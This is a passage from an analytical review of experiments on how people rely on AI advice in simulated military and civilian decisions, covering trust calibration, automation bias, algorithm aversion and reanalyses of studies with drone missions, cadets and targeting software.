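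Applied to a single case, the formula implies that people should follow the AI whenever it is more likely than they are to be right about that case. This is a better rule than following the AI 70 per cent of the time just because it is right that often.

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 95 per cent of vehicles by day and 55 per cent by night, and an analyst correctly classifies 75 per cent day or night. If half of the vehicles appear at night, both average 75 per cent. An analyst with the same switch rate day and night will score 75 per cent whatever that rate is. But an analyst who always follows the classifier by day and never by night will score 85 per cent, and one who does the reverse will score 65 per cent.

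The rule requires people to know their own chance of being right as well as the AI's, and they often misjudge their own. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried to estimate that chance for people predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Their software recorded a few of a participant's predictions, inferred the rules the participant seemed to use, and let the participant correct them. It then applied those rules to similar past cases and used how often they gave the right answer to estimate how likely the participant was to be right about the new case.

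In an experiment with 293 people, Ma and colleagues used these estimates to encourage participants to trust themselves or the AI, whichever was more likely to be right. Participants relied on the AI more appropriately than people who saw only the AI's confidence, especially when the AI was wrong, and team performance improved. The method needs past cases with known answers that resemble the new one. Such cases are plentiful for income prediction, but an analyst looking at an unfamiliar enemy vehicle may have none.

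People who generally trust automation more are not necessarily worse at judging when to trust it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, in which participants monitored automation of constant reliability. Those who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while the others detected 18.7 per cent. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to how capable the automation is, but Lee and See say this explanation needs more research.

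### Calibrating trust quickly

Case-by-case calibration is particularly difficult in a military coalition. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) consider analysts who have to use software belonging to other coalition members. The analysts may never have trained with it, so they haven't learned where it tends to fail. Its developers probably trained it on data from earlier operations, and the enemy may try to deceive it. The paper uses "rapid trust calibration" to mean setting trust quickly in such conditions and adjusting it case by case.

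They propose that the software provide two kinds of information. One is an explanation of each output. In their example, a classifier identifies an enemy vehicle, and the explanation shows that the classifier relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, and so infers that the label may be wrong.

The other is an estimate of uncertainty, which comes in two forms. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself. For example, a familiar kind of image may lack the detail needed to distinguish two types of vehicle. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's lack of relevant data, as when the enemy introduces a camouflage pattern that was absent from the training images. In that case, an explanation alone could mislead the analyst, because the classifier has not learned from images like these. If the analyst also saw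 a high estimate of epistemic uncertainty, they would have reason not to trust the label.

Tomsett and colleagues argue for this approach but did not test it on analysts, and they call their example somewhat contrived. They also acknowledge that reliable explanations and uncertainty estimates are hard to produce. Even good estimates may not be enough, since the confidence figures in the experiment described earlier improved people's calibration but not their accuracy.

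People may also fail to adjust their trust from case to case even when they learn how good the advice is. That is one reading of the results of *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 89 people saw displays of blue and orange dots and estimated what percentage was blue. They then saw a computer's recommendation, gave a second estimate and learned the true figure.

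The recommendations were very accurate at first, became poor for 20 trials and then recovered. The table gives the average errors in percentage points and the average weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards a recommendation.

| Phase | Error of first estimate | Error of recommendation | Error of second estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
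| Poor advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| Accurate advice again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 |

Participants relied less on the advice when it became worse, so their reliance had some temporal specificity. Within each phase, however, most seemed to take a weighted average of their own estimate and the computer's, with roughly the same weights no matter how far apart the two were. Love and colleagues compared this pattern with two others, in which a surprising recommendation makes people doubt either themselves or the computer. Weighted averaging fitted best for 77 of the 89 participants in at least one of the two phases with accurate advice, and for 36 in both.

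Averaging was a reasonable strategy when the advice was poor. If people's errors were independent of the computer's and roughly bell-shaped, the best weight to give poor advice would have been about 0.3, almost exactly what participants gave it. The best weight for accurate advice would have been about 0.95, so participants gave it much too little, and even less after they had seen the advice fail.

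During the poor phase, the recommendations were worse than the participants' own estimates, yet the participants' second estimates were slightly better than their first. When one estimate is too high and the other too low, averaging them cancels part of the error. An analyst can average two estimates of a convoy's length, but cannot average the labels "military" and "civilian".

### When the person and the AI share evidence

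An analyst and a classifier looking at the same video are unlikely to make independent errors, but this does not change the rule about when more switching helps. Any difference between their accuracies comes from the cases where just one of them is right. If the analyst switches in a constant share s of disagreements, team accuracy is therefore still h + s(a − h), however closely their errors are related.

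Shared errors reduce what discrimination can achieve. If the analyst and the AI are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both misjudge 9 per cent of vehicles, and perfect discrimination would give 91 per cent accuracy. If they tend to misjudge the same vehicles, and both are wrong on 25 per cent of them all, perfect discrimination would give only 75 per cent.

The double-counting model by Ozdaglar, Dingwen Kong and colleagues, introduced earlier, describes what happens when people weigh shared evidence badly. It represents evidence as a set of cues, such as the shape of a turret or the heat of an engine. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. It would be high for a classifier that analyses the same video as the analyst, and lower for one that uses radar.

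The model turns each side's cues into a number. A positive number favours one answer, a negative number favours the other, and a larger number means stronger evidence. The person multiplies each number by a weight, adds the two and chooses an answer according to the sign of the total. Two features of the person determine the weights:

- Correlation awareness runs from 0 to 1 and describes how well the person allows for the overlap. At 0, which is correlation neglect, the person treats all of the AI's evidence as new.
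- The trust weight, β, multiplies the weight that the AI's evidence would otherwise get. A value of 1 is full trust, a value below 1 is undertrust and a value above 1 is overtrust.

The trust weight describes how people use advice, not what they say about it, so in Lee and See's terms it is closer to reliance than to trust.

A person with full awareness and full trust combines the evidence perfectly, so the team is never less accurate than the person or the AI alone. With correlation neglect, the team's performance falls into one of three regions. In the region of complementarity, the team is more accurate than either alone. In the region of impairment, the person would be more accurate without the AI. In the region of automation, the AI would be more accurate without the person.

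For a person who neglects correlation, the formula for accuracy is:

team accuracy = Φ( (H + βA) / √(2(H + β(β + 2λ)A)) )

H and A measure how informative the person's and the AI's evidence is, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The person's accuracy alone is Φ(√(H/2)), and the AI's is Φ(√(A/2)). The term with λ is the penalty for double counting, and it grows with both overlap and trust.

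The AI can impair a person's decisions only if the overlap, the share of its cues that the person already has, exceeds 1 − β/2, where β is the person's trust weight. This threshold is one-half with full trust and three-quarters with a trust weight of 0.5. The AI's evidence must also be sufficiently less informative than the person's. At 90 per cent overlap, the AI starts to help a fully trusting person when its evidence is 80 per cent as informative as the person's. With a trust weight of 0.5, it starts to help at 60 per cent.

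Full trust is therefore not always best. The next table applies the formula, without accounting for correlation, to a person who is right 76 per cent of the time when working alone.

| Overlap | AI alone | Team with trust weight 0.25 | Team with trust weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 76.0% | 75.1% |
| 10% | 76% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| 10% | 89% | 85.8% | 90.6% |

In the first row, the weak AI mostly repeats what the person already knows, and full trust makes the person slightly worse than they would be alone. In the last row, low trust puts the team in the region of automation, while full trust makes the team more accurate than the AI. Full trust loses about one percentage point in the first row but gains three to five in the others. Deliberate undertrust is sometimes right in principle, but in these examples it avoids a small loss and gives up a larger gain.

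To see how real people compare, Ozdaglar and colleagues used the ChatBench data mentioned earlier. In that experiment, 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. The workers gave their own answer and their confidence in it before seeing the AI's answer. The main analysis covers 315 of these workers, whose data allowed a direct comparison.

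Accuracy rose by 21 points, from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent. The estimated trust weight was 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). Workers still switched to GPT-4o's answer in about 70 per cent of disagreements, presumably because its evidence was often strong enough to outweigh their own view even when they gave it only about a quarter of its proper weight.

With GPT-4o, the team was right 85.1 per cent of the time and the AI alone 88.4 per cent, which puts this pairing in the region of automation. With Llama-3.1-8b, the team scored 79.5 per cent and the AI alone 78.7, too close to tell apart. The workers paired with GPT-4o had some ability to tell when the AI was right. If they had switched to its answer in 70 per cent of disagreements regardless of whether it was right, they would have scored only about 80 per cent.

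Ozdaglar and colleagues then simulated better-calibrated workers, who chose whichever answer was more likely to be right given the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. These simulated workers followed GPT-4o in about 92 per cent of disagreements and scored 87.7 per cent, the 2.6-point gain reported earlier, which still left them just below the AI. With Llama-3.1-8b, the simulated workers scored 1.4 points lower than the real ones. The real workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, and with a weaker AI this seems to have helped more than a better rule for when to trust it.

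The experiment provides weaker evidence about double counting than about undertrust, because the estimated overlap was only 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama-3.1-8b, which left workers little shared evidence to count twice. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but could not show how aware workers were of the overlap. Overlap could be much higher between an analyst and a classifier studying the same image, and the trust weight of online workers answering exam questions may not apply to such analysts.

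Both AI systems also date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. In the model, any team that neglects correlation eventually enters the region of automation as the AI becomes more capable, if the overlap stays the same. A low trust weight moves the team there sooner. A force that must keep a person in charge of the decision could then recover some of the lost accuracy by persuading its analysts to give a strong AI more weight, or by reducing the overlap, for example by pairing an analyst who watches video with software that processes radar data.

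## Experiments with civilians in simulated military tasks

People can give an AI's advice the right weight only if they can find out how good it is. In military work they often can't, because nobody confirms afterwards whether the people in a building were combatants. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on this situation, in which a robot gave civilians random advice.

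### A robot with random advice

Both experiments used the same simulated drone mission, which had 12 destinations. At each one, the participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each shown for 0.65 seconds. A tick on four of them marked enemies, and a tilde on the other four marked civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant identified it as enemy or civilian and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered and rated their confidence again. Finally, the participant chose whether to fire a missile.

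To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice. The robot introduced itself as fallible and left the final decisions to the participant. It did not actually process the images, and it disagreed with the participant's first answer in half of the trials, whether or not that answer was right.

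The first experiment compared a life-sized humanoid robot in the room with a projection of the same robot. Whether the robot was physically present made no difference to how often people followed its opinions. The second experiment compared three robots on a screen: the humanoid, a machine with cameras that spoke in the same way, and the same machine giving its opinions as text. Holbrook and colleagues registered their predictions for both experiments in advance.

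| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 US adults, online |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of final identifications when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer, so their accuracy hardly changed. Assuming their first answers were equally accurate in both halves of the mission, their final accuracy over all 12 trials was about 63 per cent in the first experiment and 53 per cent in the second, lower than it would have been without the robot.

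Participants in the first experiment did not switch blindly, however. When the robot disagreed, it was right only if the participant had been wrong, which was about 28 per cent of the time. If participants had reversed 58.3 per cent of their answers regardless of which were right, they would have kept 41.7 per cent of their right answers and corrected 58.3 per cent of their wrong ones:

accuracy after disagreement = 0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 = 46 per cent

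Their actual accuracy was 53.8 per cent, so they must have reversed about 72 per cent of their wrong answers and 53 per cent of their right ones. They were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one, but not by nearly enough to make up for such poor advice, since about two-thirds of the reversals still replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The second experiment is harder to interpret. Reported accuracy was 41.3 per cent, below the roughly 45 per cent that indiscriminate switching would have given. Yet in the statistical analysis, participants were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones, which should have put their accuracy above 45 per cent. The published averages do not explain the mismatch, so only the first experiment gives firm evidence that participants discriminated between right and wrong answers.

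### Why people followed it

Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust, and suggest that participants might have been expected to realise that a robot that disagreed half the time was faulty. But twelve trials gave participants little evidence of this. Suppose a robot is right 80 per cent of the time, a person is right 72 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 37 per cent of cases, and six or more times in about a quarter of 12-trial missions. A participant who counted six disagreements could not have told this accurate robot from the random one.

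Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right. They could judge the robot's competence only from its introduction, its manner and one practice trial, in which the researchers had programmed it to agree with the participant. By contrast, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an aircraft-identification study with West Point cadets and members of the public, began with five practice trials with immediate feedback.

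In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Switching made sense given that belief, but the belief was mistaken and they had no way to check it. An analyst who receives a new classifier without its error rate is in much the same position.

Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers when it disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people switched because they thought the robot was competent, and not merely to conform. However, participants rated the robot after the mission, so following it may have raised their ratings, as with the trust scale in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The ratings also measure perceived trustworthiness, while what the paper calls trust is mostly reliance, that is, participants reversing their answers.

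The robot's random opinions also affected confidence. In both experiments, participants became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed with them. Those who kept their answer when it disagreed became 8 to 9 points less confident. Those who changed their answer had been less confident to begin with, at about 49 points in the first experiment compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Their confidence did not change after switching in the first experiment and rose by about 4 points in the second.

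Participants who had first identified civilians were also less likely to change their minds in response to the advice than those who had first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm more than bad advice to hold back. This difference matters a great deal when one kind of mistake kills civilians, but an overall reversal rate does not show it.

### Good advice that players ignored

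People made the opposite mistake in a game run by the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara. For *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) recruited 529 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online piecework, to play the Diner's Dilemma. In this game, three diners eat together repeatedly and split the bill. A diner gains in any one round by ordering lobster, because the others share the cost, but all three do better if everyone orders hot dogs.

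The two other diners were simulated and usually copied the player's previous order. How reliably they copied it varied across the three games, so players had to work out which dish would give the best results over time. Schaffer and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of orders that were optimal. Players could consult an AI adviser by moving the mouse over it.

The best version of the adviser recommended the optimal dish only 78 per cent of the time, although the advice is called flawless in the Army Research Laboratory's own account, *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019). This version had no added errors and fell short mostly because it lacked information early in each game. For two of the three groups of players, the researchers added errors to the advice, which lowered the rate to 68 and 60 per cent. The players themselves chose the optimal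 dish 59 per cent of the time, so on average they would have gained a lot by following the best version and almost nothing by following the worst.

Players followed the advice in only about a third of rounds. The Army Research Laboratory reported that they disagreed with the AI in two-thirds of decisions. But with only two dishes to choose from, players who never looked at the advice would still have matched it about half the time. The two-thirds figure therefore probably counts as disagreement many rounds in which players did not consult the adviser.

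Players who claimed to know this kind of game before they started followed the adviser less and made slightly fewer optimal orders. They also scored lower on a test of the rules. Yet on a three-question scale after the games, they reported trusting the adviser more. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these players may have wanted to please the researchers, or may have thought the adviser was good but that they were better. Another possibility is that some people tend to agree with any statement, including "I am familiar with the Diner's Dilemma" and "I trusted the Dining Guru" (the adviser).

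Explaining the advice helped little. Players who claimed the least familiarity followed the adviser in about 40 per cent of rounds with explanations, compared with about 30 per cent without. Explanations had no such effect on other players, and they made those who claimed the most familiarity less aware of what was happening in the game.

People may have followed the random robot but ignored the useful adviser because the drone mission left participants unsure of themselves, while the game showed players the information they needed and their points after every round. The robot also gave its opinion every time, whereas players had to ask for the adviser's. The robot's human manner is unlikely to be the main reason, since participants still reversed 65.1 per cent of their answers when the machine gave its opinion as text.

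This last difference matters for Holbrook and colleagues' proposal to show an AI's advice only when the person requests it. That might protect people from bad advice, but the players in the game, who could choose when to see the advice, missed much of the benefit of the good version.

### Wrong cues in the dark

In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) used virtual reality to test rapid decisions made with AI advice. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the work. The researchers analysed data from 17 people, with an average age of 24, who watched the view from a drone and identified objects on the ground as targets or not. As each object came into view, a coloured marker showed the AI's classification, red for a target and blue for anything else. Participants had two and a half seconds to answer, and then rated their confidence in their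 decision. The researchers did not measure trust in the AI.

Half the trials took place in simulated darkness. In those trials, participants were right 84.5 per cent of the time overall, but only 43.5 per cent of the time when the AI's cue was wrong. The researchers call the wrong cues deceptive, although they had told participants that the AI was imperfect.

These figures cannot show whether the AI's cues made people more or less accurate overall, because there were no trials in which people worked alone. The results imply that about one cue in six was wrong, so someone who repeated every cue would have scored 83 or 84 per cent, about the same as the participants did.

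Baker and colleagues also simulated teams by taking a majority vote of different participants' recorded answers. With correct cues, accuracy rose from 91.7 per cent for two people to 99.0 per cent for eight. With wrong cues, it fell from 46.5 to 42.6 per cent. Voting helps when people make different mistakes, but here the same AI cues had biased them all towards the same mistake. Adding more analysts who see the same classifier's output is therefore a weak safeguard against its errors.

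As an alternative, the researchers trained software to identify targets from participants' brain activity, recorded before they answered. When combined for eight people, its predictions were 68.3 per cent accurate on trials with wrong cues. Over all the trials in darkness, however, they were 91.4 per cent accurate, almost the same as the 91.1 per cent from weighting each person's answer by their stated confidence. The paper reports more than 11.7 million simulated decisions, but all of them reuse the answers of the same 17 people.

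### Agreeing first, and blaming the wrong adviser

Just asking people to judge an AI's advice can raise their trust in it. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) asked 192 people to act as imagery analysts. Of these, 149 came from Mechanical Turk and 43 were students at a graduate school for military officers, so the sample was not purely civilian.

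Each participant saw 21 pictures in which a simulated AI had labelled and counted objects. Some had to agree or disagree with the AI's description, while others only acknowledged it. All then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to delegate the decision to the AI. Humr and Canan use this rating to measure trust, though it is closer to a measure of intention to rely on the AI.

People who had first agreed or disagreed gave higher trust ratings. The AI was the same for all groups and was right only 48 per cent of the time, so the extra trust had no basis in its performance. The study did not analyse whether participants judged the pictures correctly, so it does not show how the extra trust would have affected accuracy.

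Humr and Canan explain the effect with quantum probability, a branch of mathematics borrowed from physics. They start from the ordinary law of total probability:

P(delegate) = P(agree) × P(delegate if agree) + P(disagree) × P(delegate if disagree)

They calculated the right-hand side from the people who had to agree or disagree, and found that it did not match the share of the other group who would delegate. But the right-hand side is the overall share of the first group who would delegate, so the mismatch is the same finding that the question changed people's answers. A quantum model can describe that change, but a simpler account might too, such as people feeling committed to a view once they have expressed it. Either way, software that makes an analyst confirm or reject every label could raise the analyst's trust without improving the labels.

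A person with several AI advisers also has to work out which one caused a bad outcome. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, using a naval strategy game and funding from the US Office of Naval Research. They analysed data from 26 people, all of whom played video games. Each commanded five aircraft and decided every minute how many to launch to defend their own carrier and how many to send against the enemy's. One AI advised on defence and the other on attack. Each person played six games of up to seven minutes.

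Individual decisions in the game had no right answer, so the researchers measured performance by the final score, which compared the damage to the two carriers. Players did best when they launched their defenders late and a few at a time, but the defensive adviser favoured launching several as soon as the enemy arrived. Players should therefore have questioned its advice after a bad game. Many instead kept the same defensive strategy and delayed their attacks, a change that had less effect on the score.

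Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions because they saw the result only after making a long series of them. The evidence is indirect. The researchers identified the best strategy from the scores in these games, and players who departed from the AI's plan then received different advice. Players also rated their trust in each adviser from 1 to 5 after every game. The researchers do not analyse those ratings in the paper, but the ratings could show whether players lost trust in the attack adviser after defeats that the defensive adviser had helped to cause.

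### How the results bear on the paradox and on soldiers

The game study comes closest to testing whether people who trust an AI more make better decisions. Players who claimed familiarity reported more trust and played slightly worse, but both links were weak, so the more trusting players were not necessarily less accurate. In the drone mission, people who thought the robot was intelligent reversed more answers and so probably lost more accuracy, though the same readiness to switch would have helped them if the robot's advice had been good.

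None of these experiments properly tests whether a change that raises trust leaves accuracy unchanged. Humr and Canan raised trust but did not analyse accuracy. Holbrook and colleagues found that the two more humanlike robots raised reversals by 3 to 4 percentage points in their second experiment. The formula for team accuracy implies that, with random advice, this increase would lower team accuracy by only about half a percentage point over the whole mission, which is too little to detect easily.

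The 2025 virtual-reality study could not test the claim that people miss a larger share of a better AI's errors, because its AI had only one level of accuracy. A companion paper, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), compared an AI that was right 78 per cent of the time with one that was right 90 per cent of the time. When the AI's cue was wrong, people answered correctly in 50.2 per cent of cases with the less accurate AI and 61.1 per cent with the more accurate one. They therefore missed a smaller share of the better AI's errors, contrary to the claim, but that AI was also slower, so its accuracy may not be the reason.

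The effect of missing information carries over best from civilians to soldiers. People who cannot check an adviser's record have to judge the adviser by other signs, and military analysts cannot check error rates that nobody has measured either. The shared mistakes in the virtual-reality study should also carry over, since they arise whenever several people see the same wrong cue and give it some weight.

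The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Holbrook and colleagues pretested their task to make sure people would be neither too certain nor too uncertain to consider the robot's opinion, so the reversal rate partly reflects how hard they made it. They also state that the task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants had to remember a symbol that had vanished and could not look again to check their answer. An analyst can often replay the video, compare it with another sensor or ask a colleague, which makes it easier to tell a right label from a wrong one.

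Soldiers also differ from these participants in training and experience, which could make them rely on the AI more or less. An analyst who has studied thousands of vehicles has better reason to overrule a classifier than a student who has just learned the task. But the analyst may also overrule it out of overconfidence, as the players who claimed to know the Diner's Dilemma did.

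## Experiments with cadets and serving personnel

The civilians in the drone mission had learned their task only minutes before a robot began advising them. People with military training might weigh such advice better, but they might also defer to it more because they expect to make decisions too fast to check everything. One experiment gave cadets and civilians the same task, and several others tested only military personnel.

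### The same task for cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. Participants classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice trials, they completed ten scenarios with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds each. In the first five, they could find the answer by comparing the picture with a guide. The last five were harder, and some hid one of the three features completely.

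After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still being tested. They also randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct, so the advice was wrong about half the time, regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be.

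The public sample came from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, who gave the task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew more. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence. For the comparison with West Point, the researchers kept only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

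| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Reported rate of following wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Reported rate of rejecting right AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The two groups reported almost the same trust, but the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often. This suggests that a trust score does not reliably indicate how well people use advice.

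However, the score averaged people's reactions to seven general statements, such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting" and "Organizations use artificial intelligence unethically", so it did not measure trust in the adviser. Only one statement was about accuracy. Among the public, people who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among the cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. The average concealed that the cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but more doubtful about its accuracy.

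### What the error rates count

The rates of 9.0 per cent for the public (143 of 1,592 trials) and 3.9 per cent for the cadets (20 of 516) understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the totals appear to include every easier trial in which an AI gave advice, right or wrong. Each person did five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so we would expect about 1,560 such trials for the public and 524 for the cadets, close to the actual totals.

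The AI was wrong in only about half of these trials. When it was wrong, the public therefore followed it about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent. Kahn and colleagues fitted a statistical model to only the trials with wrong advice and found nearly the same rates, 18.2 and 8.3 per cent.

The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. They come from 718 of the public's roughly 796 trials in which the AI was right, and 229 of the cadets' roughly 258. With only two labels, people can reject right advice only if their first answer was wrong. If all of these were real rejections, both groups would have started with the wrong answer in about 90 per cent of the trials with right advice, far worse than guessing. The counts therefore almost certainly include trials in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the participant kept it.

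These counts support neither Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, nor their conclusion that cadets were as averse to algorithms as the public.

The switching figures allow a rough estimate of how the AI's advice affected accuracy, since participants who switched after right advice corrected an error and those who switched after wrong advice introduced one. If exactly half of the advice was right, the public corrected about 78 wrong answers and changed about 143 right answers to wrong ones, which lowered their accuracy by about four percentage points. The cadets corrected about 29 and introduced about 20 errors, a gain of about two points. That gain is uncertain, because a slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice could erase it.

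The cadets probably distinguished right advice from wrong, because their accuracy did not fall. It would have fallen if they had switched indiscriminately to the answers of an adviser that was right only half the time. If their first answers were as accurate as in practice, they switched about half the time when right advice contradicted them, but only about a tenth of the time when wrong advice did.

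The public's results look more like indiscriminate switching. The counts would have been the same if people's first answers were right 65 per cent of the time and they switched in 28 per cent of disagreements, whether or not the AI was right.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes working with AI, may explain the cadets' results, but they acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice, the public did barely better than chance, so most of them had good reason to follow any adviser that seemed competent, while a cadet who was right three times in four had less reason to do so.

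The statistical model provides some evidence against this explanation. It covers 870 trials with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, attitudes to AI, knowledge and experience of AI, age and sex. Cadets' odds of following the AI were still about 0.4 times the public's. No other factor, including practice scores, clearly predicted errors. But a score from five practice trials is a crude measure of skill, so some of the difference between the groups could still come from the cadets' greater ability.

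The model also showed no link between more favourable attitudes to AI and the number of errors. This is relevant to the claim that people who trust AI more do not decide better. However, the model used general attitudes to AI and covered only trials with wrong advice. More trusting people may have gained more when the advice was right.

Knowledge and experience of AI had no clear effect, so the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found in the larger survey did not reappear either. But the new model tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed an effect that rises and then levels off.

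The two groups differed in other ways. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become widely used. They argue that this gap matters little, because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of participants' first answers, but their willingness to accept an AI's correction could well have changed in three years. The cadets were also 72 per cent male, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample, and they received a little course credit for taking part. Surveying American students of the same age in the same month would have isolated the effect of military education much better.

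Cadets did respond to the description of the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when it had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. (The paper's summary tables give overall switch rates about twice as high as these, so the comparison is more reliable than the levels.)

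Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description in this experiment gave no information about whether the advice was right. The result therefore shows that cadets adjust their reliance to what they hear about a system's testing. Paying attention to test results is a good habit, but false claims about testing would mislead them.

### Labels that made no clear difference

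Australian officer cadets barely reacted to an AI's advice in a task where they could see the evidence themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. The cadets were familiar with shooting scenarios from their training, and almost half had completed a university course in military ethics.

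Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, filmed with actors, and controlled a simulated remote weapon with a mouse. In each clip, a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. The rules of engagement allowed shooting only after positive identification of hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels that imitated object-recognition software, and others had no labels. The researchers told the cadets that the labels could be wrong.

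Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. The object the stranger carried mattered much more. In one set of clips, it was either a rifle or a camera. If the published model is a standard logistic regression, its coefficients imply that with higher-resolution video, cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the object was a rifle but only about 29 per cent when it was a camera. That would mean they usually shot the person with the camera, which the rules did not allow.

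A correct label could have helped a great deal here. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets preferred to trust their own eyes, and that the warning about wrong labels may have made them ignore the labels altogether. If so, the warning would have prevented automation bias but caused disuse.

The experiment was too small to establish that the labels had no effect. In the higher-resolution camera clips, given the margin of error, correct labels could have raised or lowered the rate of right decisions by about eight percentage points. In the other set of clips, where the stranger held a gun or a phone, cadets were already right about 95 per cent of the time when the video was clear, so labels could have improved their decisions only slightly. The researchers say it would be hasty to conclude that such labels would make no difference in real operations.

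### Strikes proposed by an AI

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two far larger experiments. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers planned to have participants assess target intelligence from either an AI or human analysts, to see which source they deferred to more.

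*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises the results. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this gap. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, which legal and ethical writers on military AI often assume, but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

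The researchers describe their main finding as algorithm aversion, but they measured how often participants approved strikes, not whether those decisions were correct. Rejecting an AI's proposal is algorithm aversion, as defined earlier, only if the person should have followed the proposal. Participants who thought the software was more likely than an intelligence officer to mistake a civilian for a fighter had good reason to be more cautious about it. The experiments could show algorithm aversion only if the software and the officer were equally reliable and participants had reason to know it.

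People can prefer human sources and still show automation bias. Suppose half of the proposed targets are civilians, and people approve 70 per cent of the strikes proposed by humans and 60 per cent of those proposed by an AI. They trust the AI less but still approve too many of its strikes.

The effect of more information is also unclear. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. A reader commenting on that post says the second experiment included three points of source data for each strike. If the first did not, the researchers were comparing two separate experiments, and other differences between them might have contributed to the change.

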